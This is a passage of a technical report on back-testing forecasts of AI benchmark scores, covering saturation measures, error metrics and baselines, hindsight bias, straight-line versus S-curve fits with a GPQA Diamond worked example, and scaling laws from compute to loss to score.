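# Backtesting benchmark extrapolation methods on historical AI benchmarks

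## What it means to back-test a benchmark forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually from 0% to 100%. Because the tasks stay the same, the scores of successive models show progress over time. Forecasters often fit a line or a curve to these scores and extend it to estimate what the best model might score in a year or two. Back-testing is a way to find out, without waiting, how far to trust such a forecast. The tester picks a past date, makes the forecast using only the scores that existed on that date, and compares it with the scores that later models got. The term comes from finance, where traders test investment rules on old prices.

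Most of these forecasts concern the frontier score, the best score that any model has reached by a given date. This score never falls over time. Some studies instead use the best score at a given amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The series of frontier scores are short. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gathered scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and obtained seven frontier points for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and ten for HumanEval, a programming test.

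### Saturation

Benchmark scores also have an upper limit. Scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems released in March 2021, went from near zero to near the maximum in a little over four years. GPT-2, the best model in the paper that introduced the benchmark, scored 6.9%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) collected scores for MATH-500, a 500-problem subset, and the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. That difference is only five problems, which is too few to rank the five models by.

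Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Akhtar and colleagues use the word only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. When the top models' scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the term is stagnation, which can end. In slides presenting *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of a plateau that new model designs can break.

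To put a number on saturation, they compare the gap between the first and the fifth model with the noise in that gap. Write s₁ and s₅ for the two scores as fractions and n for the number of test questions. Then:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small relative to the noise. MATH-500 has a gap of 0.010, an SE of 0.034 and an R of 0.30, which gives an index of 0.92. Of the 60 text-only benchmarks in the study, 29 have an index of at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those reach 0.9. The saturated share is 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the difference is not statistically significant.

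"Nearly half" is a fair summary, but the index is looser than the definition. It uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so a benchmark whose scores have stalled below the ceiling can also rate as saturated. LiveBench, a test with regularly refreshed questions, gets 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. The index also depends heavily on how it adjusts for the size of the test, n. Ordinary sampling theory would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating. Dividing by n lowers the index for MATH-500 from 0.92 to 0.14, which is low saturation on their scale. They report that this change hardly affects the ranking of the benchmarks (the rank correlation is 0.92) but leaves only 18.3% of them in the same one of five saturation classes, so the count of 29 is less reliable than the ranking.

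Next year's score on a benchmark where models already score 99% is easy to predict, but the prediction isn't very informative. Scores near the bottom of the scale cause a similar problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that a very hard benchmark shows no difference between weak models, just as WinoGrande, an old commonsense test, would probably show none between OpenAI's o1 and o3. The period worth forecasting is the climb between these extremes, which often lasts only a few years.

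### The procedure

In an invented example, the frontier score on a benchmark was 20%, 30%, 44%, 60%, 74% and 84% on six dates half a year apart. The tester first chooses what to predict, here the frontier score on a given date, and what to predict it from. Time is the simplest input. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares six methods. Two predict the score directly from release date or training compute, and the other four first estimate a general measure of capability, then predict the score from that.

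Next the tester sets a cut-off, the date after which the method gets no data. Suppose it falls just after the third score, leaving 20, 30 and 44 visible. A straight line fitted to those three points by least squares rises 12 points per half-year and reaches 55.3% on the fourth date. The true score was 60%, so the error, forecast minus outcome, is −4.7 points. The tester then moves the cut-off forward one step, adding the 60 to the visible scores, and fits the line again. The new line predicts 72.0% for the fifth date, when the true score was 74%. After one more step, the forecast for the sixth date is 87.0% and the true score is 84%.

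A series of back-tests in which the visible stretch grows like this is called an expanding-window test. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in their tutorial *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, consider it a good design for short series because a fixed-length window drops the oldest points as it moves. They also explain that using a single cut-off is risky because the errors may reflect some peculiarity of the period that follows it. If a cut-off falls just before a sudden jump in scores, nearly every method will forecast too low, however well it does in other years.

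The lead time is how far beyond the last data point a forecast reaches. It is six months in the example, but the tester could also extend each line further. Longer lead times, which people usually care about most, get fewer tests. The three cut-offs allow three forecasts at six months, two at a year and one at eighteen months. Larger data sets have the same problem. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025), an actuarial study, holds back 20 years of mortality data and obtains 20 forecasts one year ahead but only one 20 years ahead.

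A back-test can't measure the effect of a change that hasn't happened yet, however its cut-offs are arranged. If progress suddenly slows or speeds up next year, and it did neither during the test years, the back-test will have understated the forecast's error. Hewamalage and colleagues think the understatement can be very large.

### Error measures and naive baselines

The usual summary of the errors is the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. Four misses of 5 points each give an RMSE of 5, while one miss of 20 points and three perfect forecasts give an RMSE of 10, even though the errors total 20 points in both cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

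RMSE measures the size of forecast errors but not their direction. Signed bias is the average of forecast minus outcome, so a negative bias means that the forecasts were too low on average. Bias can be zero even when the errors are large, since a method that overshoots by 15 points half the time and undershoots by 15 the other half has no bias and an RMSE of 15.

When forecasts are given as ranges, the tester checks interval coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. About 80% of outcomes should fall inside a forecaster's 80% intervals, and a much lower share means the intervals were too narrow. Standard formulas for intervals assume that the chosen curve is the right one. Nau points out in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* that when this assumption fails, the limits do not reflect the true uncertainty. Coverage is informative only over many forecasts, since with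 three it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The tester also has to check the width of the intervals, because an interval from 0% to 100% always contains the outcome.

An RMSE of 5 points would be excellent over a year in which the frontier rose by 30 points and poor over a year in which it rose by 3. Testers therefore set a method against naive baselines, rules so simple that any serious method ought to beat them. One repeats the last known score (no change). The other adds the most recent gain once more for each further period (same gain as last period). For the invented benchmark the forecasts are these, all in percent or percentage points:

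| Last visible score | Next true score | No change | Same gain as last period | Fitted straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 60 | 44 | 58 | 55.3 |
| 60 | 74 | 60 | 76 | 72.0 |
| 74 | 84 | 74 | 88 | 87.0 |
| RMSE | | 13.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Signed bias | | −13.3 | +1.3 | −1.2 |

Against no change alone, the fitted line looks like a clear success. A rule that requires no fitting at all does slightly better.

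The strength of a baseline depends on the series. If a series moves by pure chance from one step to the next, no change is the best possible forecast, and Hewamalage and colleagues hold that one cannot judge a more complex model on such data without this comparison. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, found that it also does fairly well for language models: predicting a model's next yearly accuracy from its latest one cut the average absolute error by about a third compared with using the mean of all past years. But they followed fixed models on newer and newer test questions, where accuracy drifts up for some tasks and down for others. A frontier score never falls, so the no-change forecast can never be too high, and it is easy to beat while scores are climbing. Near the ceiling, no change becomes the stronger of the two baselines and is hard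 to beat, whereas two more gains of 10 points would take the invented benchmark from 84% to an impossible 104%. A test should therefore report both baselines and give separate results for the climb and the plateau. Adding several years in which a benchmark sat at 98% would lower the RMSE of any method that respects the ceiling, regardless of its skill.

### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A curve can fit past scores closely and still forecast badly. Fitting means choosing the parameters that minimize the curve's errors on the scores before the cut-off, so small errors there are expected. Only the scores after the cut-off can test the forecast, because they were not used to fit the curve.

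Krakauer's fits to frontier scores show how little past scores can help in choosing between forecasts. For each benchmark, he fitted a logistic curve (an S-shape that levels off at a ceiling), a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-shape) and a straight line. He compared them by AIC, a measure of fit that adds a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Lower is better, and statisticians usually give little weight to differences of less than about two. For MMLU the three values are 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0, which is practically a tie. Yet the forecasts differ widely, since the logistic curve levels off at 94% and the straight line continues past 100%.

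For HumanEval, the best of the three is a Gompertz curve that levels off at 104%, a score no model can get. For MATH, the straight line has a much better AIC than the logistic curve (36.0 against 43.5), even though it is the one shape that cannot continue, since the top models already score 99%. AIC penalizes needless parameters, but it doesn't measure how well a curve predicts scores beyond the last data point. The scores themselves also reveal little about what comes next, because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, the middle looks straight, and the height of the ceiling barely affects the data until growth has begun to slow.

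The same ambiguity affects the wider debate about the pace of AI. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that recent gains may look exponential because reasoning was added to base models. They concede that data alone cannot rule out either alternative, and base their argument on a theoretical model instead.

Plots can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. When a tester updates the no-change forecast at every step, its graph is the true series shifted one step to the right, so the two lines appear to match closely. Hewamalage and colleagues explain that viewers focus on the small horizontal distance between the lines, although the error is the vertical distance. They advise using plots as a sanity check and basing decisions on error measures.

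### How hindsight gets in

A back-test is informative only if the later scores do not influence the forecast, but the person who designs the test already knows those scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) lists ways that later knowledge can affect tests of language models that answer questions about world events. Several of these have close counterparts in benchmark forecasting.

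Choosing the benchmarks is probably the easiest step to get wrong. A tester in 2026 is likely to pick well-known benchmarks such as MATH, which are well known partly because models came to score highly on them. Scores on the benchmarks in such a sample rose fast after the cut-off, so the test favors methods that predict steep growth over more cautious ones. It leaves out benchmarks on which progress stalled, where the steep forecasts would have been too high. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar survivorship bias in questions that researchers write from old news reports. A company that shut down gets less coverage afterwards, so questions about its later results seldom appear.

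The wording of the question can cause the same problem. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and a "yes" could not yet be confirmed. "When will models reach 90% on this benchmark?" has the same flaw, because a tester can grade the predicted date only if models have already reached 90%. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the test. For benchmarks, this means asking for the score on a fixed date. The tester also needs to choose the benchmarks using only information available at the cut-off, for example by taking every benchmark with at least four frontier scores by then, including those that stalled. Some of these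 will have no later scores because laboratories stopped running them. The tester can run newer models on them, or at least report how many dropped out.

Knowledge of a benchmark's ceiling, the highest attainable score, is a subtler leak. Many benchmarks contain faulty questions, and the number becomes known only after release. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors, four years after the benchmark appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a large database of scores, puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% for its three lower tiers and 40% for the top tier. It rescales the scores so that the highest attainable one counts as 100%, which turns a raw 40% on the lower tiers into about 70%. This makes sense for measuring models today, but in a back-test dated before anyone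 knew of the errors, it gives the method advance information about where scores will level off.

A back-test avoids hindsight if it sets the ceiling at 100%, uses an error estimate that was already public at the cut-off, or uses a range of possible ceilings, which widens the forecast interval. A model that has memorised a benchmark's wrong answers can still score above the ceiling implied by a published error rate. Correcting for guessing is less of a problem, because it was clear when the benchmark was released that random answers to four-option questions would score about 25%.

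Scores also change after a model's release. Elicitation, the effort that goes into prompts, tools and running time to get a model's best performance, improves with practice, so an old model may score higher today than when it was new. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort. This is a sensible way to estimate what the model can do, but it does not reconstruct what a forecaster could have seen at the time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a score as the joint product of the model, benchmark version, prompting or agent protocol, computing budget, judge and date, so the score can change even if the model stays the same.

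One of Costa's checks gives a sense of the size of this effect for the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a task, in human working time, a model completes with a stated probability. Costa compared seven models on two versions of the measure and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390). A model with twice the horizon of another on the old version had about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. Seven models is a small sample, but the result implies that a back-test using the revised values for a forecast dated before the revision starts from a steeper trend than anyone could have plotted at the time.

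Backtests in finance have the same problem. Enron restated its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a trading rule tested on those databases today uses numbers that traders didn't have at the time. The solution in both fields is to keep each figure as first published. For a benchmark score, this means recording the date, benchmark version, prompt, tools and budget with it, and forecasting only from entries that predate the cut-off. The same details are needed for the outcome, because if the early scores come from plain prompts and the final one from an elaborate agent, part of the measured error comes from the change in measurement method.

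A tester who tries a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve against the hidden scores and reports only the one with the lowest RMSE has used those scores to choose the curve, so that RMSE is no longer a test result. Smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it also uses the hidden scores, though less visibly, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn. The tester should either write down the methods, settings and cut-offs before looking at the scores and report every one, or choose the curve on early cut-offs and score it on later ones. Even with these precautions, someone who designs a back-test in 2026 knows that MATH went from 7% to 99%, and that knowledge affects which methods seem worth trying. Only forecasts registered before the outcome avoid this problem, and checking them means waiting out the full lead time.

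## Straight lines and S-shaped curves fitted to scores over time

The simplest ways to extrapolate a benchmark's scores use only dates and past results. A forecaster can fit a straight line or an S-shaped curve to the frontier scores. The two fits often nearly match over past dates but give different forecasts for the next year.

### The straight line

The formula for the line is

y = a + bt

where y is the frontier score in percent, t is time, a is the score at t = 0, and b is the gain per unit of time. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. The line assumes that the frontier gains the same number of points every year regardless of its level, so that going from 5% to 15% takes as long as going from 85% to 95%.

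The gain per year varies between benchmarks. Krakauer regressed the scores of all models, including those behind the frontier, on their release dates and found slopes from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH. Release date alone accounted for 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

A rising straight line eventually passes 100%, the highest possible score. At 34 points a year, a benchmark that stands at 80% would reach that limit in seven months. Capping the forecast at 100% removes the impossible values, but it doesn't account for the slowdown that usually starts well before scores reach the cap. Straight lines are easiest to justify for short-range forecasts. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), a system for rating how useful benchmarks still are, fits a straight line to a benchmark's scores and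 extends it by only 30 days. Because the projection is uncertain, it gets a weight of only 20% in the index's saturation measure.

### The logistic curve

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic:

y = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, k is the growth rate, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the score reaches half of L. The score y rises at a pace of k·y·(1 − y/L). Growth is roughly exponential while y is small, because the term in brackets is close to 1, and slows towards zero as y approaches L. The pace is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals kL/4. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/k, which is just under three years if k = 1.5 per year.

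If the ceiling is known, fitting the curve is as easy as fitting a line, because

ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

When L = 100%, the left side is the logit of the score, so the forecaster converts each score to its logit, fits a straight line, and converts the forecast back to a score.

A benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, so scores should roughly follow an S-shaped curve, climbing quickly while models move through that range and barely changing before and after. The logistic formula also assumes that the slowdown mirrors the speed-up and that k stays the same throughout. The Gompertz curve, y = L·exp(−c·exp(−kt)), is not symmetric. It is steepest at 37% of the ceiling, and its slowdown lasts longer than its speed-up.

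The choice between a straight line and a logistic curve hardly matters when scores are midway through their rise. If the curve has a ceiling of 100%, the straight line that touches it at the midpoint stays within 2.5 points of it while the curve is between 25% and 75%. But when the curve reaches 90%, the line is at 105%.

### Why early scores do not fix the ceiling

Unlike the line, the logistic curve needs a ceiling, and early scores contain almost no information about it. Far below the midpoint, exp(−k(t − t₀)) is much larger than 1, so the formula reduces to

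y ≈ L·exp(k(t − t₀)) = (L·exp(−kt₀))·exp(kt)

L and t₀ now appear only in a single product, so the data can determine that product and the growth rate k, but not L and t₀ separately. For example, doubling the ceiling L and moving the midpoint t₀ later by ln(2)/k, the time the score takes to double, leaves the early part of the curve unchanged.

In the invented example below, three logistic curves with different ceilings all pass through 1% at the start and 8% after a year and a half. All values are percentages.

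| Years from start | Ceiling 60% | Ceiling 80% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 42.8 |
| 4 | 51.5 | 64.5 | 75.9 |
| 5 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 93.0 |

The curves agree to one decimal place for the first eighteen months and differ by half a point after two years. On a test with 200 questions, a score near 15% has a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so a forecaster cannot tell the curves apart at two years. Three years later, they differ by 35 points.

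The problem is well known in other fields. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) uses the same approximation to show that early measurements of a growing population cannot identify its maximum size. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), adding data from the middle of the climb makes the maximum identifiable in principle, but its confidence region is still extremely wide.

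Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that logistic curves fitted before the midpoint tend to underestimate the ceiling. When they fitted curves to a simulated epidemic as it unfolded, the estimated midpoint stayed close to the date of the forecast until the true midpoint arrived. Early estimates of the ceiling tend to be about twice the current level, which is often far too low. They see the same pattern in decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, and in a July 2020 paper that forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. As a rule of thumb, they treat a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound.

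Sandberg and colleagues also tried to recover an S-shaped curve's true ceiling of 1 from five noisy points taken before its midpoint. Over 500 runs, the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These averages make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because it started by treating every ceiling between 0 and 2 as equally likely, and that range is centred on the right answer. They add that any single run is far more uncertain than the averages.

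Even perfect data might not be enough to determine the ceiling. Three exact values determine a logistic curve, but only if the process is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, so noise-free data below 0.5 cannot distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. If a fit to early scores gives a narrow range for the ceiling, that precision comes from the assumed formula.

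This matters for the dispute over METR's time horizon, which has no built-in maximum because it is a length of time. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, about five months before the release of the newest model in the data. METR's own logistic fit had put the midpoint far in the future. Given Sandberg and colleagues' work, we would expect a midpoint close to the present whether or not growth is slowing, so the date is weak evidence of a slowdown. The logistic curve also had a much smaller mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. But METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself, where the few longest horizons dominate the squared error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that it covers only data used in the fitting.

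Forecasting is easier in this respect for benchmarks than for oil production or epidemics, because a percentage score cannot exceed 100%. If forecasters fix the upper limit L at 100%, they only have to estimate the growth rate k and the midpoint t₀, which they can do fairly well from early scores. But the forecast will be too high if scores level off below 100%.

### A back-test on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. It suits a back-test because the frontier score rose from near the 25% expected from guessing to the mid-80s in two years. This report's own calculation, below, uses scores published by Epoch AI. The cut-off is the end of June 2024, by which time six models had set successive records.

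| Release date | Model | Score (%) | Guessing removed (%) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31 | 8.0 | −2.44 |
| 11 July 2023 | Claude 2 | 35 | 13.3 | −1.87 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42 | 22.7 | −1.23 |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47 | 29.3 | −0.88 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49 | 32.0 | −0.75 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 38.7 | −0.46 |

Multiple-choice scores need a correction for guessing before the logit makes sense. If a model can answer a share c of four-option questions without guessing and guesses the rest, its average score is c + (1 − c)/4, so a model that only guesses gets 25%. Solving for c gives (y − 25)/75, where y is the score in percent. Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores in the same way for its capability index, a single number for each model's general ability. The table gives the logits of c, so the S-curve runs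 from 25% to 100%.

With t in years from 14 June 2023, least squares gives

score = 32.6 + 20.0t

logit of c = −2.14 + 1.68t

For 12 September 2024, t is 1.25. The straight line gives a score of 57.6%. The S-shaped curve gives a logit of −0.05, so c = 48.8% and the score is 25 + 0.75 × 48.8 = 61.6%.

The outcomes are the record scores at about three, six and twelve months. These were 70% for OpenAI's o1-preview, from Epoch AI's table of its own test runs, then 75% for o1 and 85% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table in this section shows errors in brackets and includes both naive baselines. Because the records are unevenly spaced, "same gain" here means continuing at the pace of the last step, 5 points in 38 days.

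| Date | Outcome | No change | Same gain | Line in the score | Line in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | 70 | 54 (−16.0) | 65.1 (−4.9) | 57.6 (−12.4) | 61.6 (−8.4) |
| 5 December 2024 | 75 | 54 (−21.0) | 76.1 (+1.1) | 62.2 (−12.8) | 68.8 (−6.2) |
| 5 June 2025 | 85 | 54 (−31.0) | 100.1 (+15.1) | 72.2 (−12.8) | 82.3 (−2.7) |
| RMSE | | 23.5 | 9.2 | 12.6 | 6.2 |

Both fitted lines gave forecasts that were too low on all three dates, and the line fitted to the logit was closer each time. The straight line was less accurate overall than even the same-gain rule, although that rule's forecast for June 2025 was slightly above 100%.

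The obvious cause of the shortfall is a change in training that nothing in the six earlier scores indicated. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training.

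The record on GPQA Diamond went from 54% to 70% on a single day, then rose 15 points over the next nine months, almost exactly as fast as the straight line predicted. The line's error therefore barely changes between three months and twelve. The three errors are not independent, because they all include the same missed jump.

The frontier score moves in steps, so the exact date of the test matters too. On 11 September 2024 the record in Epoch AI's data was still 54%, and both forecasts were too high, the straight line by 3.6 points and the line in the logit by 7.5. A day later there was a new record, and they were too low by 12.4 and 8.4 points. Because the curves are fitted to record-setting dates, it is consistent to test them on such dates, but a forecaster asked about an arbitrary day should expect the record to be somewhat below the curve.

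Of the other choices that affect the fitted lines, the correction for guessing has the largest effect. Without it, taking the logit of the raw score gives a forecast of 71.6% for June 2025 instead of 82.3%, slightly worse than the straight line's forecast. The raw scores, between 31% and 54%, lie around the middle of a curve that runs from 0% to 100%, where growth is nearly straight and about to slow. The correction changes them to 8% to 39%, where growth is still speeding up.

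The correction turns small differences in score near the guessing level into large differences in logit. Raising GPT-4's score from 31% to 33% moves its logit by 0.32, while raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 54% to 56% moves it by 0.11. A model that scores 25% or less has no logit. Epoch AI's table of its own runs lists the higher score for both models and has one more record in between. Using that series changes the forecasts of the two fitted lines by at most about 1.5 points. It changes the same-gain rule's forecast for June 2025 much more, from about 100% to about 120%, because the rule's last step, over 38 days, becomes 7 points instead of 5. The rule then does worse overall than the straight line.

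The errors also depend on the source of the outcome. The table with the six records omits o1-preview, so its best score for 12 September 2024 is o1-mini's 62%. Measured against that score, the three-month logit forecast would have been off by less than half a point. Mixing developers' scores with independent ones can distort the errors as much. Anthropic reported 65% for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributes the gap to differences in test settings. Such gaps are not typical, since Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of score for eight leading models. Epoch AI's standard errors are typically 2 to 3 points, so a forecast error of −2.7 points is about the smallest this data can reliably show.

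The S-curve's ceiling is as hard to estimate here as in the invented example. Setting it at 80% instead of 100% fits the six scores slightly better, with a typical miss of 1.8 points instead of 1.9, but lowers the forecast for June 2025 from 82% to 73%. The straight line fits best, with a typical miss of 1.3 points. The S-curve with the 100% ceiling fits worst of the three, but its forecast came closest a year later.

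That ranking depends on the cut-off. Moving it to just after 5 December 2024 adds the scores of 70% and 75%, and both methods then forecast June 2025 well. The straight line gives 85.2% and the line in the logit gives 87.2%, against an outcome of 85%. The straight line is closer here, but it is less accurate than the line in the logit for a later score. AI Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a developer-reported 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026. For that date, the refitted straight line gives 105% and the refitted line in the logit gives 96.3%.

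The example also suffers from hindsight. Epoch AI dates scores by model release, not by when the tests were run, and GPQA appeared in November 2023, after the first three models in the table. A forecaster in June 2024 would therefore have seen a somewhat different series. Models are also known to have succeeded on GPQA Diamond, so choosing it as the example favours the steeper curve. A comparison across benchmarks is more informative than any single case, and *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* includes a logistic curve on release date among its six methods.

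### Lines, logistic curves and Gompertz curves compared

Krakauer's comparison covers five benchmarks, with data up to December 2025. His logistic and Gompertz curves have four parameters each. The table gives the AIC (lower is better) of every fit.

| Benchmark | Frontier points | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line | Lowest AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | Logistic, ceiling 94% |
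| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | Straight line |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | Straight line |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | Gompertz, ceiling 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | Logistic, ceiling 92% |

An S-curve has the lowest AIC on three of the five benchmarks and the straight line on the other two, but only two of these results are clear. On GPQA Diamond, the line is worse than either S-curve by about 13 AIC points, and on MATH it is better than both by at least 7.5. On GSM8K, the line is better than the logistic curve by only 0.8. The logistic curve fits those scores more closely, but its two extra parameters add 4 to its AIC.

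The MATH result is stranger because the penalty explains only 4 of the 7.5 points, so the logistic curve must also have fitted less closely than the line. A logistic curve whose parameters can take any value should fit practically as well as a line, because a short stretch from the middle of a very wide S is practically straight. Perhaps the fitting procedure restricted the ceiling or stopped before it found the best curve. Either way, the size of the line's lead on MATH is weaker evidence about the shape of progress than it seems.

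Krakauer held no scores back, so the table measures fit to known data, not prediction. On GPQA Diamond, for example, a straight line was the closest fit to the scores available in June 2024, but by the end of 2025 it was clearly the worst of the three. Gemini 3.1 Pro also exceeded the 92% ceiling, scoring 94.3% less than two months after the end of Krakauer's data.

### When each curve runs high or low

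A straight line makes predictable errors when true progress is S-shaped. The next table uses the invented curve with a ceiling of 100%. At four points on the curve, a forecaster fits a line to three scores taken six months apart and extends it by a year.

| Visible scores (%) | Forecast (%) | True score (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 8 | 14 | 27 | −13 |
| 15, 27, 43 | 70 | 76 | −6 |
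| 27, 43, 61 | 94 | 87 | +7 |
| 61, 76, 87 | 113 | 96 | +17 |

A straight line fitted before the steep part of an S-shaped curve predicts scores that are far too low, because it extends slow early growth into a period of fast growth. Within the steep part, its error is smaller and changes sign around the midpoint, so a test limited to that part would make the method look good. Near the ceiling, the line predicts scores that are too high, and the error grows as the line is extended.

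The errors of a logistic curve depend on how the forecaster chose the ceiling. If the ceiling is estimated from scores before the curve's steep part, the forecast will usually be too low, for the reasons Sandberg and colleagues give. Fixing the ceiling at 100% removes that bias but leaves the forecast sensitive to errors in the growth rate, k. On the invented curve, a forecaster who starts from a score of 8% and gets k wrong by 10% will forecast a score two years later that is about 7 points too high or too low. If the frontier score is still zero, its logit is undefined and the curve cannot be fitted.

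In the steep part, a logistic curve with a fixed ceiling is wrong mainly when the pace of progress changes. It was too low on GPQA Diamond in 2024 because reasoning models arrived, and it would have been too high if progress had stalled. These errors can be large. At the midpoint of the June 2024 fit, the score rises by more than 30 points a year, so a difference of a few months in timing changes the score by many points.

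Forecast errors are smaller near the ceiling because scores have little room left to rise. Assuming a ceiling of 100% makes the forecast too high if faulty questions keep models from reaching it. A ceiling estimated from the data can be too low, as the 92% estimate for GPQA Diamond was. The logit also becomes unstable again near 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% changes it as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, so on a benchmark of 200 questions, two lucky answers can noticeably steepen the fitted trend.

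## Predicting scores from training compute and training loss

Release date is only a proxy for whatever made a model better. Forecasters can instead use training compute as the input, because more compute usually improves models and developers choose the amount before training starts. Many researchers first predict training loss from compute and then predict scores from loss, because loss follows compute much more regularly than scores do.

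### From compute to loss

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Averaging this value over all tokens gives the loss, L, also known as log-perplexity. A model that assigned 40% to every correct token would have a loss of 0.92, compared with 0.69 for one that assigned 50%.

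Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of training tokens. The usual scaling law for loss, which Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, take as their starting point, is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + λC^(−η)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model is, because no model can predict text perfectly. λ and η are fitted constants. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the part of the loss above E by the same percentage, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

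This version assumes a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, M = D/N. In practice, developers often train a small model on more tokens than would be best for the loss, because a small model is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues' formula allows for that:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η))·C^(−η)

The exponent η is the same for every M, and only the factor in front of C changes. If M differs between the small models and the large one, a forecaster who uses the simpler formula will misjudge the loss.

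### From loss to score

For the second link, Gadre and colleagues propose

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Err is the share of wrong answers, averaged over a set of tasks, and the score is 1 − Err. The constant ε is the error rate that a model approaches when its loss is very high, and k and γ again come from fitting. To forecast a larger model's score, the forecaster puts the model's compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

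The following example uses invented constants. The loss starts at 3.0 and has a floor of 2.0, with η = 0.1, ε = 0.85, k = 4 and γ = 1. For comparison, a second loss curve has a floor of 1.8 and matches the first at 1 and 100 times the starting compute.

| Compute (multiple of start) | Loss, floor 2.0 | Loss, floor 1.8 | Score, floor 2.0 (%) | Score, floor 1.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
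| 10 | 2.79 | 2.80 | 39.5 | 39.4 |
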